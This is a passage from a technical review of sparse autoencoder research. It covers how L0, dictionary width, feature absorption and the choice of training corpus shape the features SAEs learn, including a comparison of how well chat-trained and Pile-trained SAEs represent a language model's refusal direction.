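Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that SAEs below it learn the wrong features. Researchers comparing architectures usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, with sparser SAEs reconstructing a little worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested their claim on artificial activations built from known concepts. The smallest test had five concepts with perpendicular directions, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so two were present on average. One concept, which I'll call the hub, was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

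A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. At an L0 of 1.8 (a fractional value is possible because BatchTopK's limit applies to a whole batch), the latents for the other four concepts each mixed in some of the hub's direction but none of one another's. Training started from the correct dictionary, so the mixing didn't come from getting stuck in a poor solution. When the correlation was negative, the four latents mixed in a negative amount of the hub's direction, and when it was zero, they didn't mix. Mixing increased as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the concepts.

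A larger test used 50 randomly correlated concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned them exactly. An L0 of 5 damaged every latent, and those for common concepts were the worst affected. An L0 of 18, which was too high, did less damage. Many latents were still correct, but others became mixtures of concepts.

The incorrect dictionary was better at reconstruction, the task it was trained on. At an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. A researcher who ranked the two by reconstruction at equal L0, the main measure in the original comparisons of gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, would have chosen the incorrect one.

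### Why mixing lowers the error

An example with two concepts shows where the advantage comes from. Let concepts A and B have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1. A appears alone on 40 percent of tokens, both appear on another 40 percent, and neither appears on the rest. Each token contains 1.2 concepts on average, but the SAE can activate only one latent per token.

| Directions of the two latents | Error when A is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
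|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $0.6a + 0.4b$, rescaled to length 1, and $b$ | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| $a$ and $a + b$, rescaled to length 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary fails to represent one of the concepts whenever both are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare it with the dictionary in the middle row, which tilts A's latent toward B and cuts the average error by more than half. Their calculation keeps the other latent fixed at $b$. If that latent can change too, the error falls to zero, because one latent can represent A alone and the other can represent A and B together.

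They also prove a more general result for TopK SAEs. Suppose that on some tokens latent $i$ fires while concept $j$ is present but concept $j$'s own latent misses the cutoff. Tilting latent $i$ toward concept $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the error on those tokens in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and increases the error on all other tokens only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the total error, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

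The proof doesn't account for negative mixing, although its authors suggest that it does. It assumes an SAE without offsets, and the gain comes entirely from tokens where both concepts are present, so the tilt is always positive. The trained SAEs had a decoder offset, which probably explains the difference. Suppose A and B are each present on 40 percent of tokens, and only A's latent is able to fire. The SAE can then do no better than guess B from whether A is present:

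- With a correlation of 0.4, B is present on 64 percent of tokens with A and 24 percent of tokens without it. The offset supplies 0.24 of B's direction on every token, and A's latent adds another 0.40.
- With a correlation of −0.4, the shares are 16 and 56 percent. The offset supplies 0.56 and A's latent subtracts 0.40.
- With no correlation, both shares are 40 percent, and A's latent has nothing to correct.

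Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, because most pairs of specific topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Adding this latent's direction to the activations would be a poor way to steer the model, since there may be no concept that corresponds to the negative of Harry Potter.

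### Choosing an L0

Nobody knows how many concepts are present on a typical token in a language model, so the correct L0 has to be inferred. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions in one dictionary:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert,$$

where $m$ is the width and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If two latents for unrelated concepts have each absorbed a component of 0.3 from the same third concept, their cosine rises from 0 to $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average. In the test with 50 concepts, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

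The best L0 also depends on width. For an SAE with only 25 latents for the same 50 concepts, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts present at once. The latents were also cleanest near that L0, though they still contained parts of the concepts that had no latent. A wider dictionary represents more concepts and so needs a higher L0. This complicates comparisons between widths, because an L0 that suits a small dictionary may be too low for a large one.

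They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at many values of L0. In both models, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also tested the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which train a classifier to detect a labeled concept from only a few latents. Performance peaked at about the same L0. They estimate that the correct L0 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is about 200 to 250. Most public SAEs whose L0 they could check had an L0 below 100, as did those in the original comparison of BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU.

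This evidence is weaker than the evidence from artificial data because there is no list of true concepts to check against. The $c_{dec}$ argument depends on concepts having nearly perpendicular directions. If related concepts have similar directions, a correct dictionary could have a higher $c_{dec}$ than one that omits some of them. The curve for layer 5 of Gemma was also nearly flat over a wide range around its minimum, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The agreement with sparse probing is more persuasive, because probing uses labels and doesn't depend on the angles between latents.

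Also, a single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, the latents' projections onto activations suggested that some had become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs degraded less than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, presumably because each latent has its own threshold. In the test with 50 concepts, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's method also stayed close to the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty weights.

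*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) controls each latent's firing rate instead of the overall L0. The method divides the latents into groups and halves the target rate from one group to the next, for example from 10 percent to 5 percent. During training, it lowers the bias of any latent that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of any that almost never fires. The paper reports more consistent features across seeds than with the methods it was compared to, on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The targets still have to be chosen, but common and rare concepts no longer compete under the same limit.

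### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary size affects how general the features are. A small dictionary might have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting, and it can be harmless, since someone looking for mathematics can combine the specific latents. Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent is still there but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it appears to cover.

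Suppose one latent fires on words that start with L, and the dictionary is large enough to have another for "lion". Every occurrence of "lion" starts with L, so the activation on that word contains both directions, $a$ for the first letter and $b$ for the animal. The SAE can represent it in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| The "lion" latent writes | $b$ | $a + b$, rescaled to length 1 |
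| Latents that fire on "lion" | "starts with L" and "lion" | "lion" only |
| Sum of latent activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents and a smaller L1 penalty. The "starts with L" latent then fires on "lamp" and "ladder" but not on "lion". This is the zero-error dictionary from the example with A and B, where B never occurred without A. A tight limit on active latents strengthens the incentive for absorption, but raising L0 doesn't remove it, because the SAE can always use the latent it saves to represent something else.

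Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They used linear probes to find which tokens the model represented as starting with a given letter, then looked for tokens that the matching latent missed. For instance, one latent that seemed to detect words starting with S didn't fire on "short", which had its own latent. They found absorption in hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the width or sparsity alone wouldn't eliminate it.

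A label based on the contexts where the latent does fire would still look right, since nearly all of those words start with L. Researchers find the error only when they test the latent's recall. The general latent systematically misses examples distinctive enough to have their own latents, so a researcher who uses it to count instances of a concept could miss some of the most important ones.

### What stays the same as dictionaries grow

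In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one to test whether SAEs reach a complete set of basic features. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAE had missed something. Others duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented and were useful only as replacements for its latents. The larger dictionary therefore partly extended the smaller one and partly described the same information differently, so you can't choose a width only by how much detail you want.

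"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" also tested whether the latents of a large SAE could be broken down further. It trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions instead of on the language model's activations. Many directions were sparse combinations of more general ones. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. This is good evidence that a latent in a large dictionary needn't be a basic unit. But the meta-SAE is also trained to produce sparse reconstructions, so its parts could be mixtures too, and finding them doesn't show that the language model computes its representation of Einstein from those parts.

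Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model has basic features, which they call atoms, and that only a few are active on any input. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. If so, many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.

The tests used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return once the dictionary has room for both it and the specific ones. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, recovery of the general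 feature fell and then rose as the dictionary grew.

These results challenge the idea that larger dictionaries steadily replace general features with specific ones, but they don't contradict everything Leask and colleagues found. The remaining 30 percent of features in the smaller SAEs lacked a match in at least one larger size. Peng and colleagues also emphasize that sparsity has to be set correctly. A general feature and a specific one can both fire on the same input only if the limit on active latents allows both, so a team that increases the width without increasing L0 may never see the general feature return. It is unclear how far results from embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, apply to a chatbot's activations for individual tokens.

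### Capacity and how common a concept is

Song and colleagues used artificial activations with known directions to study what happens when the width or $k$ doesn't match the data. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, the mean absolute cosine between matched directions was 0.95 for an SAE and the truth, and 0.77 for two SAEs trained with different seeds. Each true direction had several candidate matches, and the choice among them varied with the seed, so two SAEs can disagree even when both have learned the right concepts.

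With 80 latents for 800 true directions, there were too few latents for each direction to have its own, and the average cosines fell to about 0.74 and 0.62. The SAEs did little better than chance, because the activations had only 20 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of about two thirds with the nearest of 800 others.

Concepts don't share limited room equally. Song and colleagues divided the 800 directions into ten groups of 80 and made the most common group appear ten times as often as the rarest. The number of latents that matched group $i$ was roughly

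$$D_i = m \, \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}},$$

where $m$ is the width, $p_i$ is the group's frequency and $\beta$ was about 1.3. With 80 latents, this gives the most common group about 36 and the rarest fewer than 2. The rare group loses more than its lower frequency alone would imply, because an exponent above 1 exaggerates the difference.

This could explain why latents that fire often are more reproducible in real SAEs. No group has enough latents to give each concept its own, but the most common group has only about two concepts per latent, while the rarest has more than 40. When a latent has to cover more concepts, different seeds can combine them in more ways. In a further test with 400,000 directions, frequency was only weakly related to reproducibility in dictionaries of 80 or 160 latents, but strongly related at 10,000. The larger dictionaries had enough latents for the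 more common concepts to become stable, but not for the rarest.

Song and colleagues also varied $k$ on data with exactly eight active directions. They recovered the true directions best at $k = 8$, and recovery fell quickly below that value and more slowly above it. They recommend setting $k$ somewhat high, perhaps 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated true number. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but the test is weaker support than it seems because the activations had only eight dimensions. The theorem that Song and colleagues use to justify unique recovery requires every set of $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, and no 16 directions can be independent in eight dimensions. The tests with perpendicular concepts avoid this problem.

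### Why reproducible latents can be mixtures

Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found that TopK features were more reproducible across seeds at lower values of $k$. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues got the most consistent TopK features at $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried. However, a low $k$ also makes latents mix correlated concepts, so choosing $k$ involves a tradeoff.

Both findings can be true because the mixing depends on which concepts occur together in the training text, which is the same for every seed. If A's latent gains from absorbing some of B in one run, it gains in the next run too, so both runs can learn the same mixture. A higher $k$ removes some of the pressure to mix but may leave spare latents that different seeds use differently. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction can mean that $k$ is too low.

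Consistency doesn't always rise as $k$ falls. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640 and found the highest consistency at 80. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for the same layer at about 200 to 250. The SAEs differed in design and training length, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap. But a team that picked $k$ for consistency alone could end up well below the value that works best for detecting labeled concepts.

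Chen and colleagues describe TopK features as sensitive to both the seed and $k$, but rate SAEs trained with an L1 penalty as consistent. They cite Paulo and Belrose for the seed sensitivity, so this isn't independent evidence against the higher consistency that Song and colleagues report.

Direct measurements in real language models support the claim that a lower $k$ makes features more reproducible, but they can't show whether the features are correct. The claim that too low a $k$ produces mixtures is supported by a proof and by experiments on artificial data with known concepts, with only indirect support from language models. To find out how much these claims conflict in practice, researchers would need to measure reproducibility and concept detection on the same SAEs over a range of L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already trained three seeds at each L0 for two of their experiments,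 so matching the latents between those seeds would be an easy first step.

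## How the training text changes the features

Width and L0 determine a dictionary's capacity, and the training text determines which concepts it learns. An SAE learns from the activations a language model produces as it processes the text, and the model itself doesn't change during this training. Two SAEs trained on different corpora can therefore learn different features even though the model represents the same concepts in both cases.

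### Frequency and co-occurrence

The text has this influence because the loss is an average over tokens. If a concept $C$ is present on a share $p$ of them, the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = p\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid C] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{not } C],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one token. A dedicated latent that lowers the loss by $g$ wherever the concept is present lowers the average by only $pg$. When room is limited, it competes with other latents that might lower the average by more.

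Suppose a latent for the end of a harmful request would reduce the loss by 2 units each time, and a second latent, for some turn of phrase, would reduce it by 0.1 units on one token in 10,000, an average of 0.00001 per token. In a chat corpus where harmful requests end on one token in 2,000, the first latent reduces the loss by an average of 0.001 per token, a hundred times as much as the second. In a web corpus where they end on one token in a million, it reduces the loss by an average of 0.000002, a fifth as much as the second. The model's activations on any given harmful request are the same in both cases.

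The text also determines which concepts occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in a chapter on SAEs that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two concepts that always co-occur in the activations. For example, if every apology in a corpus is part of a refusal and every refusal contains an apology, the SAE never encounters one concept without the other. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ and equal strength, the SAE only encounters $a + b$, which one latent reconstructs perfectly. Adding novels to the corpus would introduce apologies without refusals, which would favor learning two latents.

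Matching by direction could miss this difference. The merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both $a$ and $b$, so it would narrowly qualify as a counterpart to each under the maximum cosine rule. The text also matters when concepts co-occur only some of the time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix correlated concepts when L0 is too low, and these correlations come from the corpus.

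### Corpora compared with seeds

In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, Seonglae Cho compared the effect of the training corpus with the effects of seed, architecture, sparsity and width. The SAEs reconstructed activations from layer 8 of GPT-2, and most were TopK. Cho counted a feature as matched if its decoder direction was close enough to one in the other SAE's dictionary. Of the four corpora, OpenWebText, the Pile and RedPajama are large, varied collections made up partly or entirely of web text, while TinyStories contains synthetic children's stories in simple language.

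With 12,288 latents per dictionary, the corpora compared as follows:

| Corpora | Matched features |
|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.2% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11.5% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |

At the same width, SAEs trained with two different seeds matched on 54.9 percent of features when both were trained on OpenWebText, and on 55.7 percent when both were trained on TinyStories. In every comparison, SAEs trained on different corpora matched on at least 25 percentage points fewer features. Different seeds can't explain this gap, because Cho used the same seed for most of the cross-corpus runs, which could have made those dictionaries more alike.

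The lowest overlaps involve TinyStories. The three comparisons that include it average 11 percent, and the other two average 27 percent. Low overlap with web text is expected, because a dictionary trained on children's stories is unlikely to contain features for computer code or legal citations. But the narrowness of the stories doesn't make the features unreliable, since features from two seeds matched about as often on TinyStories as on OpenWebText.

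Without TinyStories, the overlap is still only about half the seed baseline. That is a large effect for similar corpora, but it is based on two comparisons, both involving RedPajama. Cho left out the comparison between OpenWebText and the Pile because OpenWebText is part of the Pile. These results can't show whether the RedPajama run was unusual.

Architecture and sparsity had less effect. These comparisons also used 12,288 latents:

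| What differed | OpenWebText | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| TopK and BatchTopK | 53.9% | 42.8% |
| TopK and JumpReLU | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | 60.2% | 45.4% |
| $k = 16$ and $k = 32$ | 55.0% | 49.6% |
| $k = 32$ and $k = 64$ | 55.5% | 43.0% |
| $k = 16$ and $k = 64$ | 42.8% | 33.1% |

On OpenWebText, two architectures shared an average of 56.9 percent of their features, slightly more than two seeds of the same architecture did. There is no sign that changing the architecture had more effect than changing the seed. On TinyStories, the average was 43.7 percent, 12 points below the same-architecture baseline, which suggests that architecture did matter there.

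Both results are uncertain. The architecture comparisons mostly reused one seed, so those SAEs may have had the same starting weights, while the baseline compares SAEs with different starting weights. This could have hidden an architecture effect on OpenWebText. The baseline also uses only one pair of seeds per corpus, so we can't tell how much it would vary. Cho's list of training runs includes JumpReLU SAEs only for TinyStories, but the results include JumpReLU figures for OpenWebText.

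Cho saw no regular pattern in the sparsity results, but the fourfold difference in $k$ produced the least overlap in both corpora. On OpenWebText, doubling $k$ made no more difference than changing the seed.

As in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, wider dictionaries overlapped less. On OpenWebText, the overlap between seeds fell from 83.5 percent with 3,072 latents to 54.9 percent with 12,288. A blog post from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reports a similar baseline of about 53 percent for TopK SAEs. In Cho's experiment, 89 percent of the features in the 3,072-latent dictionary had a match in the larger one, but only 26 percent of the larger dictionary's features had a match in the smaller. These percentages correspond to much closer counts of about 2,700 and 3,100 features.

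Cho acknowledges that using nearest neighbors instead of one-to-one matching may have inflated the overlap, and that the results come from a single small model. Within those limits, there is good evidence that changing the training corpus changes the features more than changing the random seed does. The ranking of the smaller effects is much less certain.

### The refusal study

Low overlap between dictionaries doesn't show whether a particular concept is missing. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Nanda and Conmy examined this for the concept of refusal. They trained the two Qwen SAEs on activations from layer 13 of the 24-layer model, using 400 million tokens of text for each. One SAE used the Pile, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty.

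The team put both corpora into Qwen's chat format, presenting each passage from the Pile as a user message. Both SAEs therefore trained on the control tokens that mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. The model's activations on those tokens, just before it replies, carry much of the information about whether it will refuse.

Each SAE reconstructed the other's corpus moderately well:

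| Test text | SAE trained on | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LmSys | LmSys | 57 | 81.2% |
| LmSys | The Pile | 75 | 75.4% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| The Pile | LmSys | 71 | 74.2% |

From these averages you might expect the Pile SAE to be slightly worse at describing everything in a chat, but on refusal it was much worse. To measure this, Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction $r$ from the activations at the end of 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstructions gives an approximation of it:

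$$r = \bar{h}_{harmful} - \bar{h}_{harmless}, \qquad \hat{r} = W_{dec}\,(\bar{z}_{harmful} - \bar{z}_{harmless}).$$

The decoder offset cancels, so each latent contributes in proportion to how much more strongly it fires on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The LmSys SAE's $\hat{r}$ had a much higher cosine similarity with $r$ and a smaller squared error.

The researchers then tested how many latents each SAE needs to approximate $r$. They ranked the latents by the size of their contribution, kept only the top few and refitted their weights to get as close to $r$ as possible. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the LmSys SAE. The Pile SAE retained some of the information about refusal, but much of it was spread across latents that someone looking for the concept would have trouble recognizing.

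In the LmSys SAE, the two highest-ranked latents fired at the end of harmful requests, one of them often when the request was sexual. The third fired at the end of harmless instructions. The Pile SAE also had a latent for the end of harmless instructions, but its top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and its second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues caution that they inspected these latents only briefly.

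The Pile latent whose direction was closest to refusal was more general, firing on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared in the text. The researchers' intuition is that the Pile contains plenty of text that mentions harm but few harmful instructions, so a latent for the narrower concept would reduce the training loss too little. They didn't test this by varying how often harmful instructions appear. Another possibility is that control tokens are rarer in the formatted Pile because its passages tend to be much longer than chat messages.

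An SAE trained only on the instructions from LmSys, without the replies, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, despite training on only 100 million tokens, a quarter as many. This makes it less likely that the LmSys SAE's advantage came from having more text or from training on refusals. The instruction-only SAE's latent also had more influence on whether the model refused than the closest Pile latent did.

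### Four combinations of model and corpus

The activations in these experiments came from a chat model. To test whether the model or the corpus matters more, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs, one on each corpus, using activations from the Qwen base model. This gave them four combinations of model and corpus. All four SAEs had the same settings, and the two new ones had similar scores, with an L0 of about 55 and an explained variance of about 80 percent.

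The refusal direction always came from the chat model, so the base-model SAEs had to reconstruct activations from a model they hadn't trained on. Still, the SAE trained on base activations and chat text reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the one trained on chat activations and the Pile. Its closest latent was also closer to the direction than any latent in the other SAE. For this concept, training on chat text mattered more than training on the chat model's activations, which is possible only if SAEs transfer reasonably well between the base and chat models.

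The study covers one small model and one architecture, with one SAE per condition, so the seed could still account for the missing refusal latent. Two LmSys SAEs, trained on different models, both had a latent closer to refusal than any in the chat-model Pile SAE, which makes that explanation less likely. But the four SAEs may all have used the same seed, so they aren't a substitute for several seeds per condition. The researchers say that a more rigorous study would vary the seed and the sparsity penalty.

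The project began when one of the researchers found that a Gemma Scope SAE for another model, Gemma 2 2B, also needed many latents to represent the refusal direction. That SAE was trained on text like that used for pre-training. It uses JumpReLU, so the problem isn't confined to ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on general text splits the refusal direction into several features for tone and register. These include features for official-sounding deference, polite phrasing and apology. Only one of the several features promotes the word that usually opens a refusal.

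Neither case includes a chat-trained SAE for comparison, so neither shows that the training text caused the split. The split may even be accurate, since several latents could describe a refusal better than one if the model combines politeness, apology and a stock opening to produce it. An SAE trained on chat text in which these always occur together would merge them and hide the parts. The comparison in Qwen shows that chat text produces a more compact description of refusal, but not that refusal is a single unit in the model's computation.

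### What a narrow corpus gains and loses

If an SAE trained on a general corpus has too few latents to represent a concept, one remedy is to train only on text from that concept's field. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this for medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, training JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs across the whole range of L0 values. Their latents included features for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis.

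O'Neill and colleagues also tested how much of the SAEs' reconstruction error a linear function of the activation could predict. Such predictable error probably means that the SAE has missed some concepts that have their own directions. The medical SAEs left less predictable error than the Gemma Scope SAEs did. The researchers conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its field requires.

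That conclusion is too strong. Medical exam questions cover fewer subjects than web text and follow a regular format, so the same number of latents should explain more of the variation in them. High explained variance doesn't mean that each latent corresponds to one concept, as the experiments with too low an L0 showed. The team's target L0 of 20 for Gemma 2 2B could be too low even if medical text needs fewer active latents than general text. Another team trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, so the corpus wasn't the only difference.

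A narrow corpus can also make concepts harder to separate. If every training text is an exam question, a feature for symptoms can't be distinguished from one for symptoms in exam questions, because symptoms appear nowhere else in the data. Either feature might be labeled "symptoms", and only a test on other kinds of text would show the difference. Mixing extra examples of the topic into a broad corpus avoids some of this problem.

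### Text the model wrote itself

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) proposed training an SAE on text generated by the model it will analyze. They gave each model only a start-of-text token and let it generate freely, producing roughly 100 million tokens for most models. They hypothesized that training on text unlike the model's pre-training data leads an SAE to learn unstable features that describe the text rather than the model, and that text generated by the model should avoid this.

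The study trained TopK SAEs with two seeds on each corpus and matched their decoder directions using the Hungarian algorithm, with a threshold of 0.7. It first compared text generated by the Pythia base models with collections of instructions, which these models hadn't been trained to follow.

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
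| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

These results weakly support the hypothesis. On Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN differed from the model's own text by more than a fraction of a point. On both models, text from the other Pythia model gave less overlap than the model's own text, with the share falling from 71.5 to 68.9 percent for the 1.4B model and from 29.1 to 22.9 percent for the 2.8B model. Each corpus had only one pair of seeds, so it's hard to know how much of this is chance.

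Web text did not follow the pattern:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Sparse autoencoders trained on the models' own text overlapped less between seeds than those trained on the Pile for all five models, and less than those trained on FineWeb, another web corpus, for four. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models learned in pre-training, so it isn't out of distribution for them. The generated text was less varied in at least its first tokens, which covered only 8 to 10 percent of the vocabulary for the Llama models and 0.4 percent for Gemma.

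The results in these tables differ far more between models than between corpora, perhaps partly because of the training settings. Cho and colleagues used lower learning rates for some of the larger models. Every SAE with a learning rate of 0.0001 or less shared under 30 percent of its features with its counterpart, while all the others shared more than 38 percent. With only 100 to 150 million tokens of training, the SAEs with low learning rates may not have moved far enough from their random starting weights to converge on the same features. If so, the 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B is weak evidence about the model or the text.

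The SAEs trained on text generated by the models themselves did better in other tests. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on the SAEs' outputs for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and the SAEs trained on generated text came first in 12 of 18 cases. In five of seven models, they also had fewer "fake features", which the researchers define as latents that fire on more than 10 percent of random token sequences. The name may be misleading, because a latent that tracks a token's position, for example, could fire often on random text and still represent something real.

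Training on self-generated text could make a sparse autoencoder more likely to miss a rare concept. A model writing without a prompt will seldom produce a harmful request followed by a refusal, even if it reliably refuses when asked. The corpus can therefore underrepresent concepts that the model represents but seldom writes about. Cho and colleagues didn't test chat models, so it's unknown how their method would handle refusal.

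### How much text an SAE needs

The amount of text also changes which features appear, even when the source stays the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (October 2026), is the most systematic study of this. It covers ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, each trained on 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations from FineWeb text.

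Reconstruction came close to its final quality with little training data. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well the language model predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. On their scale, 0 means the reconstructions work no better than zeros, and 1 means they work as well as the original activations. On Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored on average 0.007 below those trained on 500 million. At 50 million, the gap was 0.002.

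The features took much longer to settle. The table gives the share of latents in each smaller run that had a match in the run with 500 million activations under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule:

| Model | SAE | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
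| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

After 5 million activations, the BatchTopK SAE for Gemma predicted text nearly as well as the fully trained one but had almost none of the same features by this standard. By a looser standard, which requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings agree on a partner, 67 percent of its latents already had a match, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Latents paired this loosely can respond to quite different things. In the ReLU SAEs, for example, a latent for medical topics such as cancer was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code, with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6.

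The percentages call for caution because the runs may have had the same starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 latents, that would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. Runs with different seeds would probably overlap less.

The other reason is that the amount of data may not be the only thing that changed. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with their batches of 2,048, one pass would take about 2,400 updates for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. If the smaller runs did have fewer updates, the low overlap could come from stopping training early as much as from using too little text.

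A short training run is a poor way to find features for rare concepts. A concept that occurs on one token in a million appears about five times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million. This difference would barely change the reconstruction score. Short runs also make it hard to compare corpora, because two dictionaries that haven't converged will differ even if longer training on those corpora would produce similar features.

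Feature absorption in ReLU SAEs for Gemma was worse after training on 500 million activations than on 5 million, consistently across settings. A plausible reason is that specific latents, such as one for a single word, take time to form. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a random sample and on the full data will converge to the same features as both grow. But the proof makes two assumptions that data alone can't guarantee: the loss has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of the latents, and training finds it.

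### Choosing which activations to use

Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they trained the SAEs on, while keeping the number of activations fixed. Random sampling keeps each kind of activation at about its original frequency. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen, so common kinds of activation outnumber rare ones by much less. The text and the language model stay the same, so this is a fairly direct test of whether frequency affects what an SAE learns.

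At 5 million activations on Gemma, farthest-point sampling chose activations with an average norm 29 percent larger than that of the full stream, while random sampling left the average unchanged. SAEs trained on the farthest-point samples reconstructed the original stream less well, but their latents' labels predicted firing better in 79 percent of comparisons across all models, architectures and amounts of data. These SAEs also did worse on SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal.

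These scores show that the weighting of activations changes the dictionary, but they don't show which concepts it gains or loses. Farthest-point sampling doesn't take meaning into account. It may select an activation because it has a large norm or comes from oddly formatted text, and it can't select activations from harmful requests if the corpus contains none.

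## Dictionaries trained on base-model and chat-model activations

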